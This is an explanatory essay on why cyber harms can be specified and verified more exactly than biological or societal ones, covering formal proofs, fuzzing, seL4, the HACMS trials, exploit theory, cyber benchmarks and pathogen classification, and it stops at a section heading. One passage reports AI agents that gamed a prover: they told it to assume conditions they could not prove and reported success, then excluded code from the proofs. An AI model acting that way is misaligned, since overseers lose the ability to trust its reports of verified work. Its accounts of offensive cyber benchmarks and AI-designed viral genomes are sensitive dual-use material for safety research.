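# Why cyber harms are easier to specify formally than biological or societal harms

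## What it takes to specify a harm

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort harms by field. AI systems might help attackers break into the computers that run hospitals or power grids, or help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Other possible harms are societal, such as deceiving voters on a large scale. Researchers, companies and governments write threat models for all of these, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. Many threat models depend on uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance on a task.

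Cyber harms can be stated more exactly than biological or societal harms. An engineer can write "this program never writes outside its own memory" in a form that a machine can check. Biologists have no comparable form for "this DNA sequence is harmless", and people who argue over whether a campaign damaged an election often disagree about what would count as damage. An exact statement can support a mathematical proof, or a test that a computer can score millions of times without human help. Without an exact statement, the evidence for safety depends on expert judgement and uncertain estimates.

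### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety quantitatively, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions lead to outcomes. A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, precisely enough for a procedure to decide whether one has occurred. A verifier establishes how far a given AI system satisfies the specification in the world model.

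Let π be the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If the modeller does not know the right probabilities, m returns a set of candidate probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy never causes a forbidden outcome. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

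Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a chatbot's replies never contain a certain string. Harm usually happens later, when somebody acts on a reply, so specifying harm requires a world model that predicts the output's consequences. The specification states which of those consequences are bad, since prediction alone doesn't determine that. The verifier then provides evidence that a particular system avoids the bad ones.

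Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of writing a specification. Near the bottom are the intuitions of a pool of human judges, higher up are hand-written rules for limited properties, and at the top is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Engineers routinely write limited rules, such as those that keep a robot from colliding with things or a drone inside a safe region. Rules are harder to write for more open-ended settings. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about edge cases of "harm".

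For a long time, the proof was the laborious part of formal verification. That has changed, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the leading AI models of late 2025. A correct proof is hard to find but easy for a machine to check. A language model can therefore propose candidates without anyone having to trust it, because a conventional program, the proof checker, rejects the bad ones. But the checker cannot detect a specification that doesn't express what its author meant.

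*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much a formal specification helps an AI agent resolve reported issues in real software. Agents given a correct specification resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 percent of the issues, depending on the proof language, compared with 85.0 percent without one. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to look at, but agents given the specification still did 6.9 points better on average than agents given only that information. Agents that had to write their own specification and then prove their code against it did 8.6 to 11.0 points worse than agents that received a correct one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme that funds such tools, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and wants humans to audit them carefully.

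Users must also place some trust in the verifier. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, marked as correct. For a slice of text at an absurdly distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, while its compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The fault was outside Lean's core checker and affected proofs that also assumed the compiler was correct. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this extra one.

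### Proof, check and estimate

A formal guarantee is a proof that a specification holds in every case the world model covers, or a proved bound on the probability that it fails. An automatic check decides, without human judgement, whether one attempt succeeded. A statistical estimate uses a sample of attempts to infer how often the rest fail.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. A central theorem establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Testing could never show this, because there are more possible 100-byte inputs than atoms in the observable universe. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation and set Anthropic's AI model Claude to attack the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, tools that repeatedly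 feed a program altered inputs, while other tools watched for memory access outside the program's bounds. The fuzzers automatically checked a very large number of cases, one per run.

The verified code showed no memory errors in 105,823,818 runs, but Claude found two bugs elsewhere. One was in a part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and every Lean proof assumes to be correct. A crafted 156-byte file could declare a size so large that the runtime's arithmetic wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and accepted far more data than would fit.

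A run of clean tests supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of tests. If each of n independent trials has probability p of failing, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By that rule, 300 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits Littlewood and Strigini with pointing out in 1993 that very small failure probabilities need very many trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that zero failures do not show zero risk. The same limits apply to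 AI systems. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intervals from sampled replies are correct only up to the chosen confidence level, and that their lower end is zero when no harmful reply turns up.

The arithmetic also assumes that future cases resemble the sampled ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble, which suggests a low failure rate until other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars. For the lean-zip runs, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 35 million, but that figure would mean little against an attacker, who deliberately searches for the one bad input instead of drawing inputs at random. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, observe that fuzzing gives assurance only if the deployed software never enters a state that the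 fuzzer missed, which is vanishingly unlikely for any non-trivial program.

### Sound without being exact

A proof covers all the cases in its world model and no others. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish a proof, which is a deduction about a formal model, from the statement "this machine is secure", which is an empirical claim about an object in the world. Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, violates the assumption that a cell changes only when something writes to it. A successful attack compromises the machine even though a proof that relies on this assumption is still valid.

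The same gap appears in one of the best-known proofs in computer security, which concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a machine's memory). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs, including that the hardware works as modelled and that about 340 lines of low-level code, for one family of processors, are right. One of the proofs shows that secrets do not leak between programs. It covers the places where the kernel stores information, but not timing channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

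A guarantee can account for doubt about the model numerically. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, a proof over 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance that the specification holds. Choosing ε requires experience of how often the model errs. Engineers can test a model of a processor against the chip, but such tests are much harder to arrange for a model of an epidemic or an election.

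A model can be useful without being exact. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, gives a two-line program as an example. The program reads memory block *a* if a certain flag is set and block *b* otherwise, then does the same again. It therefore reads *a* twice or *b* twice, so the second read always finds its data already in fast memory. An analysis that ignores the flag also admits the orders *a*, *b* and *b*, *a*, so it raises a false alarm that the second read may be slow. The analysis is still sound, meaning that it admits every run that can happen, so any run it rules out, such as one that reads a third block, never occurs. It is inexact because it also admits runs that cannot happen.

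For safety, a model must above all be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people soundly by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but nobody can prove a system safe in it. Narrowing the model without excluding anything real takes knowledge of the mechanism. Rules involve a similar trade-off, since a conservative limit forbids every harmful case but also forbids harmless ones. Critics doubt that proofs can work for biology even with such limits. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that biology has nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

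*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a probabilistic version of the same caution. If one of several rival theories of the world is correct, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is an upper bound on the true probability. The method weights theories by how well they fit the data in order to rule out implausible ones, and its bounds hold only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start. The method can be too cautious. In a simulated gambling game where too large a payout counted as harm, the most cautious settings blocked almost every action. The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event and leaves the process for producing data about it to later work.

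### Four questions for each field

Four questions help to establish which kind of assurance a threat model can support:

1. Is there an agreed definition of the bad event?
2. Can a procedure recognise one instance of it?
3. Can the test be repeated safely and cheaply?
4. Is the event tested the harm itself, or a proxy?

A proof requires a definition of the harm and a sound world model. Unlike an automatic check, it does not require that anyone be able to detect a violation, and the seL4 proof covers leaks that no observer would notice. Estimates depend on repeated trials, and the rule of three determines how many are needed. For every kind of evidence, it matters whether a proxy is used, meaning something measurable that stands in for a harm that cannot be measured directly. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable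 system optimises against the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

"No outsider can read this file" is a security property, a rule about what a computer system must never do or reveal. To make it exact, an engineer has to define who counts as an outsider, which the system's permissions settle, and which channels count as reading. The seL4 proof, for example, had to leave out timing channels. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone violate the property, and an exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw. To check whether an exploit works, the engineer can put a random string in the file and see whether the attacker obtains it. The test can run on a spare copy of the system, where a successful attack hurts nobody. It detects the breach, which is exactly what the property forbids. The damage that may follow depends on what the file contained and who read it.

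The claim "This DNA sequence cannot start an epidemic" is hard to specify mostly because of the words "cannot start", since epidemiologists can recognise an epidemic, give or take a threshold. A world model would have to predict how a string of letters becomes a molecule and then an organism, and how that organism infects a person and spreads through a population. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Nor could anyone ethically run the decisive experiment. A DNA synthesis company can instead compare an order with known sequences of concern, which it should flag because they may contribute to disease or toxicity. A computer can repeat that comparison easily, but it measures resemblance to known dangers, which is only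 a proxy for whether the sequence could start an epidemic.

The claim "this message does not mislead voters" is hard even to define, because true statements can leave a false impression and a false message may fool nobody. Someone also has to decide which voters count and what they would have believed without the message, a baseline that formal theories of harm take as given. Researchers can still estimate the message's average effect on participants by showing it to some of them and asking everyone what they believe. They can repeat the experiment if they recruit new participants each time. But the survey answers are only a proxy for votes, and even a measured change in votes would not show whether the message deceived people or honestly persuaded them.

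## The case that computer security defines failure exactly

A computer program is already a formal object. Its programming language fixes what each instruction means, and the processor's published design fixes what the hardware should do with it, so a security engineer starts with most of a world model. People also decide what counts as a breach. For example, a company decides whether an accountant may read the payroll file and enters that decision in the system's permissions, so nobody has to discover the answer by experiment.

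### Security properties

Most security properties concern confidentiality, integrity, availability or memory safety. An older list of caveats from the seL4 project sums up confidentiality as "no read without authority" and integrity as "no write without authority". Availability means authorised users can access the system's resources when they need them. A program is memory-safe if it uses only memory it has reserved, stays within the bounds of each block, and never uses a block after releasing it.

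Confidentiality and integrity depend on a policy that lists who has authority over what, but memory safety has the same definition whatever the program is for. Because that definition applies in a web browser or a pacemaker, one tool can look for violations in millions of lines of unfamiliar code.

Availability is harder to test. No finite test can refute the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because the answer might still come. Engineers can instead set a deadline and check it with a clock, or they can prove a narrower rule. For example, *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a rule that a program must supply, from its own share, any memory the kernel uses on its behalf, so it cannot starve other programs by exhausting the kernel's supply.

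### Non-interference

The most demanding form of confidentiality is non-interference, the rule that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. Suppose a program takes a secret input h and a public input l, and let out(h, l) stand for everything an outsider can observe of the result. The program satisfies non-interference if

out(h₁, l) = out(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

The two-line program below violates it. The secret h is an employee's salary in dollars, l is a number the outsider chooses, and the outsider sees the final value of x.

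```
x := 0
if h > l then x := 1
```

If l is 50,000, a salary of 40,000 gives x = 0 and a salary of 60,000 gives x = 1. The two runs have the same public input but different public outputs, which proves the violation. The program never copies the salary into x, but an outsider who can run it repeatedly can halve the range of possible salaries each time. Seventeen runs are enough to find any whole-dollar salary below 100,000.

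Neither run reveals the fault by itself, because 0 and 1 are both ordinary outputs. A test for non-interference therefore has to compare runs. A proof has to cover every pair of runs, because a single bad pair refutes the property. Integrity is a similar property, which requires that untrusted inputs not affect trusted data.

An engineer applying the formula still has to specify what counts as output and how much may leak. A timing channel, for example, violates the rule only if out(h, l) includes the time the program takes. Some leaks are intentional. A login screen has to reveal whether a guess was right, and the answer depends on the secret password, so strict non-interference would forbid login screens.

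### What an exploit is

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien writes such a policy for a toy server. The server stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. It releases a secret to anyone who sends the matching password, then deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so about 4.3 billion are possible. The server is secure if an attacker who sends n messages, using any strategy, obtains another user's secret with probability at most n/2³², which is no better than guessing.

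This description of the server defines what Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for how each input moves the machine from one state to another. Each state of the server is one possible collection of stored pairs. Programmers cannot buy a processor that implements exactly this machine, so they write a program that imitates it on a general-purpose computer.

The computer has far more states than the intended machine. Some represent an intended state. Others are transitory, meaning that they occur partway through a legitimate step and always lead to an intended state, whatever the attacker sends. Dullien calls the rest weird states, which correspond to nothing the programmer had in mind.

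On this account, a vulnerability is a way to put the computer into a weird state. The program usually keeps applying its ordinary steps to data that no longer mean what the programmer assumed, and the attacker's further inputs steer what happens. Those inputs in effect become instructions for an accidental computer, the "weird machine" of the title. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property of the intended machine. A malfunction that cannot lead to such a break is an ordinary bug.

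The definition covers attacks that narrower definitions miss. Many defences try to stop attackers from changing the order in which a program executes its instructions. In Dullien's example, the attacker obtains the secret without changing that order.

This definition of failure is also exact enough to support a proof. Dullien wrote one version of the toy server that keeps the pairs in a plain array and another that keeps them in a linked list, where each entry holds the memory address of the next. The attacker may pause the program once and flip any single bit of memory outside seven protected cells. The linked-list version fails because a changed address can make the server treat the wrong cells as an entry. For the array version, Dullien proved that an ordinary attacker could achieve anything the bit flip achieves by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Under the guessing bound, those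 messages give the attacker at most about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success. The proof assumes that the array version meets the bound when nobody tampers with memory.

Real software seldom comes with a written description of its intended machine. Dullien remarks that programmers often have no specification or a very incomplete one, and thinks human error in writing the program is probably the most common source of weird states. Experts also misjudge which flaws can be exploited, and Dullien cites several memory errors that much of the security community considered unusable until somebody exploited them. Without a written description, engineers can still fall back on memory safety, since hardly any programmer intends a program to overwrite memory it does not own.

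### What the catalogues record

Security specialists also share public catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. An international association of incident-response teams maintains CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System).

The 2014 Heartbleed flaw shows how they differ. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe it in *The HACMS program* as a missing bounds check in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The flaw let attackers extract secret keys from a computer without leaving a trace.

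| Catalogue | What an entry records | Heartbleed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One publicly disclosed flaw, with the affected products | CVE-2014-0160 | Flaws nobody has reported; whether a particular installation is open to attack |
| CWE | A kind of flaw | CWE-125, reading outside the bounds of a block of memory | Whether any particular product contains it |
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | 7.5 in version 3.1 | In the base score, what the affected computer is used for |
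| ATT&CK | A technique that attackers have used, grouped by its purpose | An instance of exploiting a public-facing application | Techniques nobody has observed; the point at which an activity becomes a breach |

CWE comes closest to a list of specifications. A tool can check for some entries, such as out-of-bounds reads, without information about the program's purpose. Other entries, such as improper access control, describe a mismatch between what the software permits and what its owner wanted, so a tool can find them only if the owner has specified what the software should permit.

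CVSS calculates a score from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires an account or a mistake by a user, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The arithmetic is exact, but analysts supply the answers. They rated Heartbleed as having a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Its base score is the same for a hobbyist's website as for a hospital.

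ATT&CK gives investigators a shared vocabulary for describing an intrusion, but much of the behaviour it lists can also be legitimate. One of its techniques, for example, is logging in with a valid account, which employees do routinely. A match with an entry therefore does not establish that anyone has violated a security property.

### How a test environment decides

An automatic check needs an event that a computer can recognise. The simplest is an attacker recovering a random string, often called a flag, from a protected file. With 128 random bits, the chance of guessing the flag is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a correct answer shows that the information got out, but not how. An attacker who finds a copy that the tester left in a log file by mistake will also pass.

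To check memory safety, testers run the program with a detector that keeps a map of the addresses the program may use. The detector compares each access with the map and halts the program at the first violation. It commonly places forbidden gaps between blocks of memory to catch small overruns. A larger overrun can jump across the gap into another valid block and go undetected, so an alarm is much stronger evidence of a violation than the absence of an alarm is of safety.

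*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An AI agent's main task is to write an input that reproduces a vulnerability, given a description of it and the program's code. If developers have since repaired the vulnerability, a checker can run the input on the old and new versions of the program and accept it only if it makes the old version fail but not the new one.

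Some attacks change a system instead of reading data from it. For these, the tester specifies a target state, such as altered contents in a protected file or a process running with administrator's rights, and checks after the attack whether the system is in that state.

None of these checks requires the tester to know how the attack will work. *FrontierCyber*, a 2026 benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, uses this to test AI models on real phones, databases and other systems with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the attacker's starting position and the objective, such as reading a file in a phone's Downloads folder from an app that has no special permissions. The model can obtain a hidden flag only by achieving the objective.

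The check can therefore confirm a breach through a flaw that neither Irregular nor the manufacturer knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, while solving 86 of 226 challenges. The check's ability to confirm such breaches is the benchmark's most important feature for the argument about specification, because an engineer can define the forbidden outcome completely without listing the ways to reach it.

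Partial success is less clear-cut. A model may find a real flaw, or even exploit it, and still not reach the objective. Irregular places markers at intermediate steps to detect some of these cases. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably bypassed the browser's limits. Where there is no marker, experts read the record of the run and judge whether the model found a promising route or built a useful part of an exploit. A scoring agent helps them, and Irregular calibrates it against the experts' grades.

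The experts also have to judge how hard a flaw is to find. Nobody knows this in advance for an undiscovered flaw, so Irregular predicts it from features such as the programming language and how closely people have already examined the code, then revises the prediction after seeing how models perform. Difficulty also drops once a flaw becomes public, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. A failed run is ambiguous, unlike a recovered flag, because the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none to find.

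### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C. The seL4 project first proved that this code does what its specification describes and nothing more. Further proofs show that a system obeying the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality between the programs running on it, and that the machine code matches the C, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

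Some versions of seL4 lack some of the proofs. In 2026 the seL4 project announced that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was complete, which finished the set of security proofs for that design. Heiser adds that verification still covers only single-core configurations.

Besides the assumptions about hardware and low-level code, seL4 relies on about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs leave out. The proofs also assume that devices able to write directly to memory do not misbehave. Security depends on how the owner sets up the system too, because the kernel will correctly let one program write to another's memory if the owner has given it permission. Proving integrity or confidentiality gives some check on the specification, although Heiser points out that people's expectations of it are informal and no proof can cover them all.

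The defects reported in two verified programs lay outside what had been proved. The seL4 project reports that since finishing its first proof in 2009, it has found no functional defect in verified code, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the hardware assumptions. This is the developers' own account, but an independent test of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, produced the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues recount how the programming-language researcher John Regehr found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. CompCert's bugs were confined to an unverified section and the model of the hardware.

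### Attackers against proofs in HACMS

In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), the American defence research agency DARPA set professional attackers against vehicles running verified software. Under the threat model, the attackers had complete knowledge of each design, including the source code, but no physical access. The model also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

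The attackers, called the Red Team, first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by disconnecting its operator and then posing as the operator.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was memory-safe and that it discarded malformed messages and messages from unauthenticated senders. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft. That proof does not cover messages lost on the way, so an attacker could still jam the radio. The Red Team had another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in.

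The second phase was a harder test of the proofs. Engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, and divided each onboard mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. The Red Team received full administrator rights in the Linux partition. The team destroyed the camera application during a quadcopter flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls on either aircraft.

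In the third phase, the researchers added verified software that keeps an aircraft inside a set area. Neither malicious software loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived already infected could make the helicopter leave that area. According to DARPA, the final attack took place while Little Bird was flying with two test pilots on board.

Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence by itself, since a better team or a longer trial might have succeeded. The trials are more persuasive because the damage stopped where the proofs implied it would. The attackers wrecked the unprotected application, as expected, but got no further, even from inside the computer. However, Fisher and colleagues deal only with implementation errors. They list other ways a system can be compromised, including weak passwords, careless users and side channels, which the programme did not try to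 rule out by proof.

### Proofs that AI systems write

The main objection to formal verification used to be the amount of expert labor it required. The first seL4 correctness proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, by Heiser's count. Fisher and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide, and advised against verifying existing programs because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together.

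AI systems now do much of the proving. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives whole lemmas to a general-purpose coding agent with no special training in theorem proving. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a specially trained language model with conventional proof tools to prove up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Whole projects are harder because a change to one function can invalidate proofs throughout the code. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole projects, requiring them to write both the programs and the proofs.

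*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the standard formal model of the processor.

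Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a listed set of errors. The theorem does not require the system to print anything, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that one can run xv6 to check that it does. They also did not prove non-interference, so the verified kernel could in principle leak one program's data to another without contradicting the theorem. This makes the result narrower than seL4's, even though the hardware model is far more detailed.

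Agents have also begun to verify the proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new checker for Lean and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler or runtime. A colleague of de Moura's therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A user can run both checkers, and the two compilers are unlikely to have the same fault.

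Someone must still write the specification, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, and Philipp (2026) shows in *The Prover Is the Judge* that it can leave much out. Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and a prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand. The proofs show that a few components compute the right function, but for most, including all the communication protocols, they show only that errors such as overflows or out-of-bounds access cannot occur.

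The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some conditions, it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof. Human review caught the first evasion. Philipp still relies on review to enforce the rule because excluding code is sometimes legitimate.

Other defects survived even though the agent did not cheat. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two items in the formula that produces the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had required a proof that the formula was correct. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which could not read it. The published SSH standard gives the correct order, so it was clear which program was wrong.

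## The case that biological harm has no exact definition

When two SSH programs behave differently, engineers can consult the published standard to see which is wrong. Viruses and bacteria have no such standard because nobody designed them to meet one. Biologists can read a microbe's genome letter by letter, but whether the microbe causes disease also depends on whom it infects and under what conditions.

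The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) sets out this argument in detail. The US Select Agent Program restricts who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It identifies them by name, on a list that had 82 entries at the time, and people who break its rules risk up to ten years in prison. The Council, which advises the US government on science, asked a committee what it would take to replace the names with properties predicted from DNA. The committee answered that nobody could predict those properties reliably, or was likely to in the foreseeable future.

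### Pathogen, host and environment

Pathogenicity, the ability to cause disease, depends on the host as well as the microbe. The bacterium *E. coli* lives harmlessly in the colon of almost everyone, but some strains cause urinary infections. Animals carry one strain, O157, without symptoms, while in people its effects range from barely noticeable diarrhoea to death. Cholera toxin acts on the gut lining of most animals, yet only humans get cholera. Some microbes cause disease only in people with weak immune defences. Sometimes the immune response itself produces the symptoms.

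A list of an organism's genes is not enough to determine whether it is dangerous. The National Research Council committee counted 193 genes in the smallpox virus, including 64 virulence genes, which affect how severe a disease is. Camelpox virus has a similar number of virulence genes, yet the committee described it as harmless to people. Cowpox virus has more, but it causes only a local sore, and Edward Jenner used it to vaccinate people against smallpox. Individual features are also unreliable indicators. In influenza, a short stretch of one surface protein usually distinguishes severe strains from mild ones, but the 1918 virus, associated with 50 million deaths, appears to have the mild version.

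The committee ranked biological predictions by difficulty. Predictions about a single protein are the easiest, followed by those about pathways, in which several proteins act together, and then those about a whole organism alone in controlled conditions. The hardest predictions are about how two or more organisms will interact in their natural environment, and pathogenicity and transmissibility arise only at that level.

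In 2010, it was still difficult to predict the shape of even a single protein. One prediction contest included two artificial proteins that differed in three of their 56 building blocks but folded into entirely different shapes. The teams that got both right seem to have already known about the project that produced them. At least a quarter of the genes in bacterial genomes also had no known function. Biologists have no equivalent of a processor's manual that would let them work out how a changed protein alters an epidemic.

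### A policy designation

The committee found no single characteristic that makes a microbe a pathogen and no clear boundary between pathogens and other microbes. One microbe may be highly virulent but spread poorly, while another spreads easily but causes only mild illness. Ranking the two by danger requires a judgment about how much each trait counts.

The official list also reflects considerations outside biology, including public perception, economic impact, intelligence about adversaries and the availability of treatments. For example, a new vaccine can make an agent less threatening without changing its genome. Even perfect biological prediction therefore could not reproduce the list. The National Research Council committee called "Select Agent" a policy designation rather than a scientific description because of these considerations. It also found the criteria unclear, and suspected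 that some agents were listed mainly because someone had once experimented with them as weapons.

A definition can rest on a policy decision and still be exact. A government can decide which names are on a list, just as a company decides its own file permissions. But it would have to predict whether a new organism will make people ill. The prediction could at best give a probability, and the committee doubted that a probability would ever be certain enough for a law that sends people to prison.

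### Predicting and classifying

The committee distinguished between predicting what a sequence will do and classifying it as a member of a known family. A biologist predicting whether a genome is dangerous has to work out how the organism would behave in a host, whereas a computer classifying it only has to compare it with known sequences and decide which side of a boundary it falls on. Software already classified sequences well in 2010. It could immediately recognise the standard influenza genes in an unfamiliar influenza-like genome, but it could not predict whether the virus would cause severe disease in humans.

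For each listed agent, the committee outlined a list of genes that a working genome needs. A genome with all of them would legally count as that agent. But having all the genes doesn't guarantee that a genome works, so some genomes that met the definition would never produce a live organism, and only an experiment could show which ones. The definition would also have to exclude vaccine strains, which may differ very little from the dangerous originals. The committee thought the system was feasible but did not recommend it, because it had not examined the costs or the effects on research.

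Classification would let DNA synthesis companies check sequences automatically, but only for a proxy for harm. The committee accepted the proxy because it expected the most plausible threats to be known agents or modified versions of them. It suggested a "yellow flag" for suspicious sequences outside the boundary, which would prompt a company to contact the customer without automatically involving the police. Scientists would review the flags and remove any that the evidence did not support.

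### What AI models have changed

The committee also argued that nobody can design a genome to do a particular thing without being able to predict what it will do. It therefore judged an entirely novel synthetic bioweapon implausible. It thought reliable prediction of pathogenicity might be decades or even more than a century away.

The 2010 committee knew of only a few modest successes in designing a protein from scratch, and AI has since made its assessment of single proteins out of date. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, the Council's parent body, describes how AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 known protein structures and can predict new ones with significant accuracy. It also concludes that AI tools can already design toxins, although their harm would probably stay local. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language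 model* (2025), Merchant, King and colleagues used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, to generate new genes with intended kinds of function, and tested them in the laboratory.

The National Academies were more cautious about whole organisms. They said models might capture particular features related to virulence, but lacked data and could not easily represent networks of interacting genes. They also said no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Palya and Nelson (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the first working AI-generated genomes appeared about five months later.

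Those genomes belonged to viruses that infect only bacteria. The New York Times (2026) reports that researchers at the Arc Institute trained Evo further on one such virus and about 15,000 of its closest relatives. Evo then generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made 285 of the most promising, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural one. The researchers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

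People disagree about how novel the results are. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the model to one trained on many copies of a famous poem that then writes a close variant. Palya and Nelson also note that the genomes are still similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to detect them.

The experiment nevertheless weakens the committee's link between prediction and design. The researchers could not predict which genomes would work, and 269 of their 285 best candidates failed. They found the 16 that worked because they could test each candidate on a dish of bacteria. There is no comparable test for whether a virus would cause disease in people or spread among them, so the experiment does not weaken the committee's view of the hardest level of prediction.

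Its case for classification is less secure, because it assumed that new agents would be rearrangements of known genes. *From prompts to genomes* notes that generated sequences can diverge substantially from known relatives and still function, in which case similarity is weaker evidence about them. In the summer of 2026 the US National Institutes of Health barred experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. The policy restricts purely computational work only if it involves an "entity of concern". Smallpox plainly qualifies, but Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that there is no consensus on how to judge a virus made by an AI model.

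### Simulating a whole body

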